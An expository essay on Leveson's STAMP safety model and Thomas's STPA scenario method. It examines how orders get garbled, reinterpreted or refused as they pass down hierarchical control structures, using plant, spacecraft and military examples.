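# Lower-level controllers as actuators: how orders change on their way down a hierarchical control structure

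## Control loops, levels and process models in STAMP

The Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) is a model of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it on the idea that safety is a problem of control. In this view, people, organisations and machines have to keep a dangerous process within certain limits, and accidents happen when they enforce those limits badly. Most of this enforcement is indirect. A legislature passes a law, a regulator writes rules under it, a company adopts a policy to satisfy the rules, and several steps further down a person or a computer turns a valve. The order can change at any of these steps, even when the people involved are trying to carry it out.

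In a hypothetical example, a worker nearly suffocates, and the safety director of a chemical company orders that nobody may enter a storage tank until someone has tested the air inside. The manager of one plant has forty tanks and two gas meters, so he writes a procedure that requires the shift supervisor to test every tank due for cleaning, and sign a permit for it, at the start of each shift. The supervisor does this at six in the morning. At two in the afternoon, a cleaner relies on the eight-hour-old permit and climbs into a tank where the air has gone bad since the test. Nobody refused the order, and the signed permits on file at head office show full compliance.

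### What a controller needs

The director wanted to preserve what STAMP calls a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold if people are to avoid a loss. Here the constraint is that nobody is inside a tank without breathable air. An analyst who uses STAMP starts from the constraint and works out why the controls did not enforce it, whereas older accident models start from events, usually the failure of some part, and link them in a chain. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can establish how reliable a valve is without knowing much about the plant, but cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing what surrounds it.

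Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the 2004 paper that introduced STAMP, recounts a chemical accident in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere. No component failed, and the software did what its requirements specified, but the design lacked a constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst is.

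Enforcing a constraint requires a control loop. A controller (a person, an organisation or a machine) chooses a control action, which may be a command, a rule, a budget, a standard or a setpoint. An actuator carries out the action on the controlled process. Sensors then measure the process and return the measurements to the controller as feedback, which informs the next action. The loop has to keep running because outside disturbances keep pushing the process off course. A controller's control algorithm is the procedure or reasoning it uses to choose an action based on its information and goals.

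Leveson gives four conditions for controlling a process, which her 2004 paper credits to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Her example of a very simple controller, a room thermostat, meets all four. Its goal is to keep the room at the setpoint (the goal condition). It can affect the room by switching a heating element on and off (the action condition), and it can determine the room's state through a temperature sensor (the observability condition). It also contains a tiny model of the room, made up of the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes (the model condition). When the temperature in the model is below the setpoint, the thermostat starts the heating. The sensor registers the rising temperature, the model updates, and the heating stops at the setpoint.

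The safety director has a goal and, at least formally, a means of action, but her information about the tanks is much poorer than the thermostat's reading of the room temperature.

Delay makes control harder even where all four conditions hold. An actuator may respond late to a command (engineers call this dead time), the process may take a while to react to the actuator, and sensors may take readings only at intervals. The controller then has to allow for lags that it often cannot observe directly. In the tank case, the supervisor takes only one reading per shift, although what is being measured can change within an hour, and the procedure does not account for this delay.

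### Process models

The model condition matters most for explaining accidents. In their handbook for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a process model as the controller's internal beliefs. "Belief" is a loose word for what a thermostat has, but it is useful because the model must contain the same sort of information whether it is in software or in somebody's head. Leveson lists that information as the required relationships among the system variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state.

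Accidents often happen when a controller's process model does not match the actual process. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed the car deck doors were shut and left the mooring. The software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander registered false signals from the sensors on its landing legs as touchdown and shut off the descent engines; according to Leveson and Thomas, the craft was still 40 metres up. Both actions were reasonable given the captain's belief and the value stored in the lander's software.

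Controllers high in an organisation also need process models, but at a different level of detail. The manager of an oil refinery needs some idea of how well the staff maintain the safety equipment, how well trained the workforce is, and how far people follow the safety requirements. The chief executive of the company that owns the refinery needs a broader model that covers all the sites in much less detail. Neither can inspect everything in person, so their models are only as good as the reports they receive. Leveson cites as a basic principle of system theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

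Reports can also measure the wrong thing. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve and received a false signal that it had responded. The wiring detected electrical power to the valve rather than the valve's position. Similarly, the permits on file at head office record that a supervisor signed a form, but the director takes them as evidence about the air in the tanks.

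### Loops stacked into a hierarchy

In a regulated industry, many control loops sit one above another, and STAMP calls the whole stack the hierarchical safety control structure. Each level imposes constraints on the one below it. A reference channel carries goals and constraints down, and a measuring channel carries up feedback on how well the lower level enforced them.

STAMP's hierarchy of levels has earlier origins. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, treated legislators, managers, work planners and system operators as levels of a single system for managing risk. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, developed this approach into the hierarchical model on which Leveson built. Her 2004 paper adopted the ideas in the model's upper levels and extended control theory to the machinery, where Rasmussen and Svedung had used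 chains of events. It also added a hierarchy for system development alongside the one for operation. Her 2011 book set out the theory and its methods at length.

The table lists the main communications at each step. It simplifies Leveson's general diagram, which she drew with American industries such as air transport in mind.

| From upper to lower level | What passes down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|
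| Legislature to regulator | Laws; the founding and funding of agencies | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
| Regulator to company management | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties | Incident and operations reports, certification information, whistleblowers' disclosures |
| Company management to project or operations management | Safety policy, company standards, resources | Status reports, risk assessments, incident reports |
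| Project management to designers and builders | Safety standards, design constraints, test requirements | Hazard analyses, test results, progress reports |
| Operations management to operators | Work instructions, operating procedures | Problem reports, change requests, audit reports |
| Operator to automated controller | Commands and settings | Displays and alarms |
| Automated controller to physical process | Signals to actuators | Sensor measurements |

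The regulator shares its level with courts, insurers, trade associations and unions, all of which can constrain a company. Project management belongs to the development hierarchy and operations management to the operating hierarchy. The two hierarchies need to communicate. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines the assumptions in its safety analysis about how they would fly and maintain the aircraft, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs.

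Control actions at the upper levels of the hierarchy consist mostly of words and money. They become signals with one definite meaning only near the bottom, and even there the feedback can mislead, as it did at Three Mile Island.

In the public water supply of Ontario, Canada, several levels of control must together enforce a single constraint. Leveson analysed this system because *E. coli* bacteria had contaminated a small town's water. One constraint at the top is that nothing may compromise water quality. The federal government has to establish a public health system and make sure it works. The province has to set up regulatory bodies, give them codes and resources, and check that they do their job. The local utility has to add enough chlorine to kill bacteria and measure how much remains in the water. Measuring the remaining chlorine gives quick feedback, while laboratory analysis of water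 samples takes longer but is more accurate. If the utility adds too little chlorine, the constraint is violated even if the province's codes are well written.

Leveson and Thomas use authority and goals to distinguish control from the influence that people lower down have on their superiors. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but the declaration is feedback because the pilot has no authority over the controllers and does not manage the airspace. An instruction from air traffic control to the pilot is a control action because it comes from a party with authority over the flight and serves a goal beyond that flight, such as keeping aircraft apart. Control can also skip levels. For example, pilots who normally brake through an automatic system may be able to brake by hand in an emergency.

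### Four kinds of inadequate control action

STAMP sorts the ways in which a controller can go wrong into four. In STPA, analysts go through each control action in a system and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe under any of them. Leveson and Thomas use an automatic brake controller on an airliner as their example:

1. The controller does not provide a control action that safety requires. The aircraft has landed with the automatic brake armed, and the brake command never comes.
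2. The controller provides an unsafe control action. It commands braking during a normal take-off. Braking too weakly after landing, or more on one side than the other, also belongs here.
3. The control action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brake command arrives too long after touchdown.
4. The control action stops too soon or goes on too long. Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

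Leveson and Thomas describe the four as provably complete, with subcategories for actions of the wrong size or direction. They also insist that an action is unsafe only in some context. Braking is what an aircraft needs on landing and may run it off the runway if it comes late in a take-off, so a list of dangerous commands without circumstances would be useless. (If a command were dangerous in every circumstance, engineers would leave it out of the design.)

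The same list works for people and organizations. Leveson and Thomas apply it to a flight crew deciding whether to switch the brake controller off. An analyst could also apply it to a regulator whose standard comes too late, after the industry has built its plants, or to the permit in the tank case, which came too early.

### Orders provided but not followed

On Leveson's account, every accident has at least one of two general causes. The first is that the controller did not enforce the safety constraints, because it left out a necessary control action, mistimed it or cut it short, or took an unsafe one. The reactor accident is an example, since the computer carried out its instructions but the instructions were inadequate. The second is that "appropriate control actions were provided but not followed". The safety director's order is an example of this, since it was sound when she issued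 it but had become a different order by the time it governed anyone's behaviour at the tank.

Leveson gives the example of an operations manager whose instructions would enforce the safety constraints, but whose operators ignore them. The manager may also have no feedback channel that would reveal this. Orders can also fail in subtler ways. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control actions that are not executed from those that are executed improperly. A command to an aircraft's brakes, for example, may never reach the actuator because of a wiring error, or the actuator may respond so slowly that the braking is insufficient. They also consider the possibility that the brakes come on although no controller sent a command. The organisational counterpart would be a rule that workers follow although no manager issued it.

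The handbook warns beginners that "a control structure does not assume obedience". An arrow from one box to another in a STAMP diagram means that the first can send orders to the second, but doesn't show what the second will do with them. Obedience is also not always desirable. Pilots may disregard an instruction from air traffic control when the safety of the flight requires it, and a plant whose staff carried out every order to the letter would lose one of its protections against bad orders. Describing an order as "not followed" therefore does not imply that anyone was at fault.

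How one describes what went wrong also depends on the level from which one looks. To the safety director, the supervisor is part of the actuator that carries her order to the tank, and the order was provided but not followed. To the cleaner, the supervisor is a controller, and the problem is that the permit was signed eight hours too early.

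## When the actuator is itself a controller

In a short passage on actuators and controlled processes, Leveson considers commands that would keep a process within its safety constraints if the process implemented them. She gives four reasons why it may not:

- The reference channel loses or distorts the command.
- The actuator, or some component of the process, has a fault.
- The process lacks something it needs from another part of the system, such as electrical power.
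- A disturbance from outside affects the process and the controller does not handle it.

A valve can illustrate all four. The cable to the valve can break, the valve can stick, the compressed air that moves it can run out, or a surge in the pipe can force it open again.

Leveson adds that in a hierarchy the actuator or the controlled process may itself control something at a lower level, and that it then has the same flaws as any other controller. This makes the list of things that can go wrong much longer. Earlier in the chapter she groups a controller's flaws into three kinds. Its inputs may be wrong or missing, including the orders it receives from above. Its control algorithm may be unsuitable from the start, or become so when the process changes. Its process model may not match the process. For human controllers and actuators, the context they work in also matters.

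The classification is therefore recursive, meaning it applies again to its own parts. If the actuator is a valve, "the actuator did not carry out the command" is nearly a full explanation, since an engineer can take the valve apart and find the corrosion. If the actuator is a plant manager, the same sentence explains very little, and the analyst has to start again with the manager as the controller. The remedy may change as well. Resending a command helps if a bad cable dropped it the first time, but a manager who misunderstood an order will probably misunderstand it the same way again.

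### A valve and a plant manager

A hypothetical chemical plant has two pumps for circulating the hot oil that cools a reactor, one running and one on standby. The standby pump's seal has split, so the company's operations director orders the plant manager to take that pump out of service until fitters have replaced the seal. Elsewhere in the plant, a control room commands a valve to close. The table compares what can go wrong with the two orders.

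| What goes wrong | Valve (order: close) | Plant manager (order: take the pump out of service) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or garbled order | The cable breaks | The email goes to his predecessor |
| Breakdown | The valve sticks | He falls ill and has no deputy |
| Missing inputs | There is no compressed air to move the valve | He has no fitters on site |
| Outside disturbance | A pressure surge forces the valve open | A flood keeps his staff at home |
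| Misreading | Does not arise | He thinks "out of service" means "not for routine use" |
| Wrong beliefs | Does not arise | He thinks the fitters have already replaced the seal |
| Competing goals | Does not arise | He also has to keep a standby pump available |
| Justified refusal | Does not arise | The other pump has just failed, and the reactor will overheat without this one |

Leveson's four reasons apply to both the valve and the manager. Misreading, wrong beliefs, competing goals and justified refusal are further reasons that apply only to the manager, because a plain valve has no beliefs or goals.

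Even where the valve and the manager can fail in the same way, the effects differ. A valve without compressed air stays where it is. In *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, Stringfellow (2010) observes that a manager whose maintenance budget is cut can no longer do everything he is responsible for, and also learns that head office gives maintenance a low priority. The cut therefore acts as a second order, which may contradict the written one.

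Spare actuators are also less useful when they are people. Engineers can fit two valves in series, so that one will close if the other sticks. Stringfellow thinks organisations often misapply this kind of redundancy to staff. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the assistant bosun and the first officer were both responsible for making sure the bow door was shut. The conditions that kept the assistant bosun from the door also affected the first officer, and each may have assumed that the other would check it.

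Engineers can build something like refusal into a valve. An interlock, for example, can block a command to open while the pressure is too high. But it works only in circumstances its designers foresaw, whereas the manager can refuse on unforeseen grounds. Stringfellow argues that to do this he needs a model of the organisation as well as of the plant. He has to know whom to approach, which channels are likely to work, and whether the change he wants is politically feasible.

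An actuator is itself a controller if it uses its own information to choose its action, whether it is a person or a machine. A valve with its own processor and sensors can store a false value and act on it, as the computer on the Mars Polar Lander did.

### Thomas's scenarios and his model of a controller

STPA requires analysts to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. Some users found this step ad hoc. Thomas (2024) gives a stricter procedure, with four classes of scenario, in his teaching slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. His main example is the Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe control action is the computer's command to shut down the engines while the craft is in the air.

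- **Unsafe controller behaviour:** The touchdown signal correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the computer shuts the engines down anyway.
- **Unsafe feedback:** The lander is in the air, but the signal does not show this.
- **Unsafe control path:** The computer sends no shutdown command, yet the engines receive one, perhaps from another controller.
- **Unsafe process behaviour:** The engines receive no shutdown command and stop anyway, perhaps because the fuel has run out.

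The real loss involved unsafe feedback. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors registered the vibration, as their specification required. According to Thomas, the software also lacked a requirement that would have blocked the shutdown. The safety assessors missed this gap because they relied on methods designed to find failures.

Unsafe control paths and unsafe process behaviour cover the cases where the controller did nothing wrong. To find them, the analyst assumes that the controller acted correctly and asks how the process could still end up as if it had not. For example, if a missing command would be dangerous, the analyst assumes that the controller sent it. Then either the process never received the command (an unsafe control path) or it received the command and did not respond (unsafe process behaviour).

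Unsafe controller behaviour is harder to explain, because the controller had correct information about the danger and still made a dangerous decision. Analysts can simply ask people who know the system why it might do that, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project. For more rigour, Thomas provides a generic model of a controller with six elements:

- **Responsibilities** are what the controller is supposed to achieve, for example a desired end state.
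- **Interpretation** is how the controller uses what it receives to update its process model.
- **The process model** holds its beliefs.
- **Decision making** is how it chooses a control action (its control algorithm).
- **Internal state** is the mode or condition it is in, such as partly disabled.
- **Other inputs** are any further orders and information that reach it, which may conflict with the input the analyst started from.

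The element for responsibilities in Thomas's model fills a gap by giving the analyst a definite place to look for competing goals. Leveson wrote in 2011 that one could treat people's value systems as inputs to a controller, but that this would oversimplify them, and that it was too early to classify such influences. Thomas divides responsibilities into fixed, dynamic and adaptive ones. Fixed responsibilities are part of a controller's design, and adaptive ones are those the controller develops and changes for itself. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), a shorter tutorial on the same method, describes dynamic responsibilities as control actions that the controller receives in real time. The director's order is a dynamic responsibility, and the manager has to fit it in with his existing ones.

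Interpretation can go wrong in much the same four ways as a control action. A controller may fail to update a belief, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon or too late. It may also start from a default belief and keep it because nothing arrives to correct it.

Thomas reports that the method has found overlooked ways a loss could happen in every application so far, including catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. These are the developer's own results and mostly concern aircraft, vehicles and software, so there is less evidence for using the method on managers. He concedes that the method takes longer to teach and says it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

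### One order at two levels

Suppose the plant manager reads the director's order on Friday, tells his planners not to schedule the pump for normal running, and leaves it connected as the standby. On Sunday night the other pump trips. The shift supervisor starts the standby pump, as the operating procedure requires, and hot oil sprays out of the split seal and catches fire.

At her level, the director is the controller, the pump is the controlled process and the manager is part of the path between them. She gave the order, but nothing reached the pump to keep it from starting. This is an unsafe control path. An analyst who stopped there would write "order not properly executed" and might recommend a more strongly worded memo.

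One level down, the manager is the controller, and the same failure becomes his unsafe control action. He does not order the fitters to isolate the pump (shut its valves and lock off its power) while its seal is split. The analyst can then apply Thomas's classes again. If the maintenance report described the seal only as "worn", the manager had unsafe feedback. If he did order the isolation on Friday, but the job sat unread in the fitters' queue all weekend, that was another unsafe control path. If the fitters shut the valves properly, but one of them let oil through, that was unsafe process behaviour.

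In this case, though, the manager had an accurate report and never ordered the isolation, so the analyst has to explain his decision. Each element of the generic model suggests a possible reason:

| Element | Possible reason for leaving the pump connected |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | He answers for cooling the reactor as well as for preventing leaks |
| Interpretation | At his plant, "out of service" means that planners do not schedule a machine; at head office, it means that nobody can start it |
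| Process model | He believes the running pump will last until Monday |
| Decision making | He normally has equipment isolated only when a fitter is ready to work on it |
| Internal state | He read the order at the end of a double shift |
| Other inputs | A standing instruction from the production department requires a standby pump whenever the reactor is hot |

The remedies differ too, and a more strongly worded memo would do little about either problem. A company-wide definition of "out of service" would resolve the misreading but not the conflict with the standing instruction. Somebody with authority over both the operations director and the production department would have to settle that conflict by deciding whether the reactor may run without a standby pump.

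Thomas's standing instruction also takes the analysis back up the hierarchy, whereas Leveson's two sentences justify only going down a level. When an input to a controller is an unsafe control action by another controller, analysts record it and examine it by the same process. The supervisor who started the pump therefore needs an analysis too, as would any further levels in series between the director and the pump. The process ends at parts such as the isolating valves, which can be examined for corrosion and pressure but have no beliefs or responsibilities.

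### What counts as reinterpretation

If the manager did take "out of service" to mean "not for routine use", he reinterpreted the order. A reinterpretation is a change in the content of an order made by the controller carrying it out, with or without intent. He may have misunderstood the phrase, or he may have used its vagueness to keep his standby pump. The difference affects how much he should be blamed and what would prevent a repeat.

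A garbled order can look the same to the director as one the manager reinterpreted. If a clerk enters the wrong pump number when copying the order into the plant's work system, the manager may isolate the wrong pump even though he followed the order he received.

An order can also be defective when it is issued. Leveson gives an example from the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where American fighters shot down two friendly Black Hawk helicopters. The fighter pilots had instructions to switch their radios to a plain mode for a list of aircraft types that could not receive jam-resistant broadcasts. The list omitted the Black Hawks, so following the radio instructions exactly left the helicopter crews unable to hear the fighters.

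When a part breaks, the content of the order stays intact but the action does not happen. For example, a manager orders an isolation, the fitter turns the valve's handle, and the stem snaps.

The author of an order may also revise it. If the director phones on Saturday and allows the pump to remain as a standby, she changes the content of the order, but she has the authority to do so. Revisions become dangerous when news of them does not reach everyone. According to Leveson, one factor in the 1998 loss of contact with SOHO, a solar observatory in space, was that nobody had told the operators about a functional change to a gyroscope procedure. An observer who knows only the new version of an order may think that people still following the old one have reinterpreted it.

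An analyst can usually separate these cases by comparing the order as issued, as the subordinate received it and as the subordinate passed it on. A difference between the issued and received versions suggests a garbled message. A difference between the received version and the one passed on suggests reinterpretation, unless the order's author revised it in the meantime. If all three versions agree and the pump still starts, the problem is further down the control structure.

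Open refusal differs from reinterpretation. If the manager writes back that he will not isolate the only pump still cooling the reactor, the director knows that he has not carried out her order, and she can respond. Adding detail to an order does not always change it either, since most orders leave some latitude to the people who carry them out.

### Objections to the label and to the hierarchy

Leveson describes the pilot as the main actuator of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Some readers will object that calling a pilot or a manager an actuator reduces people to parts. Seeing people this way can have practical consequences, because the natural response to a faulty part is to replace it. Stringfellow describes managers who treat their staff like this after an accident, blaming and firing individual operators and retraining the rest. The remaining operators then become reluctant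 to report safety concerns.

Stringfellow nevertheless keeps the word "actuator". In her view, it describes a person's role in relation to someone else, and everyone in that role also controls something. For example, a project manager in charge of a spacecraft's software directs an engineer to implement the requirements, so the engineer is the manager's actuator. The engineer also controls the implementation and may direct junior programmers. But Stringfellow rejects the idea that a human actuator can simply "fail" as a brake does, because a person is a complex system.

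She also lists what people need to carry out orders well. They must understand a command, trust it and feel motivated by it. They must be able to report problems with it, propose an alternative, and raise safety concerns with their superiors without fear of punishment. They also need to know how to communicate, for example whether to volunteer information or wait for a request. Stringfellow suggests giving human actuators their own feedback channel to the controller, so that they can say when they need more resources to carry out a command. None of these needs would apply to a valve. Her reply seems adequate as long as the analyst goes on to examine the person as a controller, but an investigation that ends with the actuator's failure does treat the person as a part.

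A separate objection is that real organisations do not behave like stacks of control loops. Lintern and Kugler make a moderate version of this objection in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*. They accept that the hierarchy captures something essential about organisations, and they call Leveson's treatment of it far more detailed than anything before. But they see her model as based on the servomechanism, a device that corrects itself by comparing its output with a command. In the model as they describe it, the lower level does the work and the upper level compares the result with what it intended. They think this leaves out "mindfulness", the management researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's term for staying alert to a changing situation and continually inquiring into it.

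Lintern and Kugler give two examples of how rules imposed from above can have harmful effects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted heavy locks to cockpit doors. In 2015, a Germanwings pilot used the lock to keep his colleague out and crashed the aircraft. After the railways Union Pacific and Southern Pacific merged in 1996, managers imposed new operating procedures without understanding the details of the work, which disrupted operations and seems to have led to several accidents. Lintern and Kugler would prefer organisations to hold firmly to core values and be more flexible about how people put them into practice.

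A lower level that is itself a controller has its own goals, beliefs and feedback, and compares the feedback with its goals. A shift crew, for example, can notice a leak without head office. STAMP does not require a strict ladder of command either, because two controllers may share a process or exchange information sideways. Leveson also discusses trouble that crosses the lines of command, citing a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although these made up only a small share of all areas.

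Other parts of the objection still stand. Labelling a box "process model" does not explain how a good supervisor notices a faint smell of oil and looks for the cause. An analyst who finds dozens of hazards may also be tempted to write a procedure for each one. Lintern and Kugler rely on individual accidents, so they show that rules can backfire but not how often. However, they recommend only that organisations keep the hierarchy, add mindfulness to it, and use rules sparingly where the work is unpredictable.

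### Choosing how to draw a subordinate

Since one person can be both an actuator and a controller, the analyst has to choose which to draw. The analyst can reasonably draw a subordinate as an actuator if it is possible to list in advance everything the subordinate might do with an order, and if Leveson's four reasons cover the ways the order could go wrong. A worker who opens a gate when a light turns green comes close to meeting both conditions. This simpler drawing is also useful early in a design, before anyone has decided who will do what.

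The analyst should draw a subordinate as a controller if the subordinate has information that his superior lacks, answers to somebody else as well, gives orders of his own, or might have good reason to refuse an order. The plant manager meets all four conditions. An explanation that ends with "he did not follow the instruction" is another sign that the analyst should draw the subordinate as a controller.

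Examining every subordinate in this way could make an analysis endless. Thomas tells analysts to look for solutions to the broad scenarios first, and to refine a scenario only if they find none. In the pump case, the director could have had somebody remove the fuses from the pump's motor and send them to her. The manager's understanding of "out of service" would then have made no difference to the leak, and the analyst could have kept treating him as an actuator. But the reactor would have had no standby pump, and the manager might have been the only person who knew whether the reactor could safely run without one.

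## Turning a general order into local instructions

An order from high in an organisation usually states a goal or a limit. Before anyone can carry it out, people lower down must work out what it requires at their site, with their equipment, on a particular day. This is interpretation in the ordinary sense, which is wider than Thomas's use of the word for how a controller updates its beliefs.

### From a goal to a procedure

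The instructions for the reactor whose computer left the cooling water at a low rate can all come from one goal. Leveson starts with the requirement that the temperature inside the reactor must stay below a certain level. If the designers decide to control the temperature with a condenser, they need a constraint, missing from the real design, that water must flow whenever catalyst does. If they then have software enforce it, the programmers need a rule that the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

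Each version of the order is easier to carry out and check than the one before, but it also depends on a decision someone made in writing it. The valve rule protects the reactor only if water flows when the valve is open. If a pipe blocks, the software can follow its rule perfectly while the reactor overheats, and a programmer who has seen only the valve rule has little reason to consider that possibility.

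Each engineering project usually tailors its company's policy to its own needs and may add to it. According to Leveson, the upper level may provide only general goals and constraints, and the lower level adds details that suit its immediate conditions and local goals. For example, a government or company standard may require a hazard analysis, while the system's designers choose how to do it, which affects the hazards they find. The designers' superiors can keep some control by insisting on approving the detailed procedures.

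The amount of latitude varies. Leveson takes from Rasmussen the point that a superior at any level may prescribe actions closely or may set performance objectives and leave subordinates many ways to meet them. Her conditions for managing by objectives are demanding. Superiors have to state explicitly which values should guide decisions, and they need an effective way to pass those values down. They also have to evaluate how decisions at each level affect the objectives, and they need feedback on the results. (Investigators of several spacecraft losses criticised a poorly handled move from "oversight" to looser "insight".)

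Delay is one practical reason to give lower levels latitude. A safety standard can take years to write, and the technology may have changed by the time it appears. A common response is to delegate responsibility to a lower level, which gets its information sooner. Leveson writes that when technology changes quickly, the lower levels may need to add to the controls they receive or modify them to fit the situation. On her account, some of these changes help keep the hierarchy working.

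### Remote supervisors and local actors

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, describe a similar arrangement in military command, air traffic control and nuclear power plant control rooms. A remote supervisor controls a process through intelligent "local actors", typically giving several of them plans and procedures. These plans and procedures are often inadequate when local situations vary unexpectedly, so the local actors have to adapt them, relying on their understanding of what the supervisor intended. They also have to coordinate, since each may be adapting the same plan.

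In STAMP terms, a local actor is a lower-level controller, and the reference channel has to carry an order's intent as well as its wording. The US Army has tried to make this routine. It added "commander's intent" to its main operations manual in 1982, and the 1993 edition defined it as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates should be able to use even when the plan no longer applies.

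Officers do not always write such a statement. At the National Training Center in California, one brigade commander gave a long statement of intent that mostly told each unit where to go and what to do there. A unit that could not complete its task would have learned little from the statement about what to do instead. Later, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, replied that if the battalion got this wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. This reply explained the purpose of the battalion's task, and Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at the military academy at West Point, thought it was arguably the clearer statement of intent.

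Even a good statement leaves things out. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) distinguishes explicit intent, which is in the words of the order, from implicit intent, which includes the commander's unstated expectations and constraints. Two commanders could issue identical statements and want quite different things. Subordinates usually learn the implicit part slowly, often by making mistakes.

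### Shattuck's study of commander's intent

Shattuck tested whether subordinates would do what their commander wanted once events departed from the plan. Four active-duty US Army battalions took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. The battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the purpose of the study. The company commanders, four in each battalion, knew only that they were taking part in an exercise in developing operation orders.

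Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The order came from an actual training scenario and included maps. The commander and his staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to turn this into company orders and brief them back to the battalion commander, so both levels could notice misunderstandings before the test.

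An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer complete their assigned task but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, they had completed the task easily and had to decide what to do next. According to Shattuck, the statements of intent contained enough information to guide a decision in both situations. The battalion commanders explained what they expected each company commander to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders then judged whether those answers matched their expectations.

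This produced 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the answers, or 53 per cent, but six of these matches were doubtful.

| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The decision matched and followed from the commander's intent | 11 |
| The decision matched by coincidence, because the company commander had misinterpreted the information | 3 |
| The battalion commander accepted a substantially different decision as "along the right lines" | 3 |
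| The decision did not match | 15 |

Without the doubtful cases, the match rate falls to 34 per cent. A superior who sees only the resulting action would count the three coincidences as successes, but the same misinterpretation might lead to a different action next time.

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The others generally did not refer to the statement of intent.

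They also made other mistakes. One decided to move his company when there was too little time, so the enemy would have caught it from the side. A few refused to act without more information, and some had information about enemy units but did not use it. Others kept to their assigned task after an unexpected event nearby had put the larger objective at risk. Sometimes the two levels disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant, much as the plant and head office did over "out of service".

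Only some of these mismatches are misunderstandings of the order. A company commander may know exactly what his superior wants and still misjudge how long it takes to move his unit. The 34 per cent therefore reflects everything between the order and the decision, including tactical skill. Better statements of intent would have prevented only some of the mismatches.

The sample is also very small. Sixteen company commanders answered twice each, under four superiors, so the 32 episodes are not independent. Even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 11 matches in 32 would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. Company commanders who had served longer under their superiors did not seem to do better, over a range of a week to 21 months, but a study of this size could easily miss such an effect.

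Because the investigator wrote the situation reports to make the plan inadequate, the result shows little about how often subordinates depart from orders on an ordinary day. A match also does not mean that the decision was good, since a company commander may sometimes have had a better idea than his superior.

In related later work, Orvis and colleagues evaluated a training exercise with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. After the exercise, subordinates' questionnaire answers agreed more closely with their leaders'. The study did not repeat Shattuck's test, and the exercise's developers ran the evaluation themselves, without a comparison group.

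### The Black Hawk shootdown

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down the two Army Black Hawks whose type was missing from the fighters' radio list, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station whose crew directs other aircraft, was on duty. Leveson analyses the accident using official reports, a book by Scott Snook and one by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims.

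The rules of engagement set out what pilots had to do before firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued general guidelines, and the US European Command had peacetime rules for its own area. The commander of the operation in northern Iraq adapted the rules to local conditions, and the President and the Secretary of Defense approved the changes. Although the area was a combat zone, the operation kept the cautious peacetime rules because several countries were flying there. The rules were meant to slow any confrontation enough to allow time to check the target.

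The rules changed again before they reached the pilots. According to the accident report, briefings and individual crew members' understanding simplified them. As a result, some pilots did not know that they had to consider how difficult identification could be, that defectors had to receive safe conduct, or that an aircraft might be in distress and its crew lost. The simplified rules therefore gave pilots fewer reasons to hesitate, although providing such reasons was part of the rules' purpose.

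The rules also required crews to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS who represented the commander. He expected the F-15 pilots to ask him what to do, but some pilots believed they had the authority to act themselves if a threat was imminent. The lead pilot never contacted him, and only seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shootdown. The officer heard the pilot talking to an AWACS controller but did not expect him to fire so soon.

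It is hard to tell how much of this was misinterpretation, because the military kept the rules secret and the pilots gave their accounts while facing possible criminal charges. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored the command officer's instruction to break off another intercept, and afterwards they received an oral directive repeating their duty to report to him. This counts against a simple misunderstanding. Leveson also mentions the F-15 pilots' rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due in the area soon afterwards and might have claimed the target. She concludes that nobody can establish the F-15 pilots' motives.

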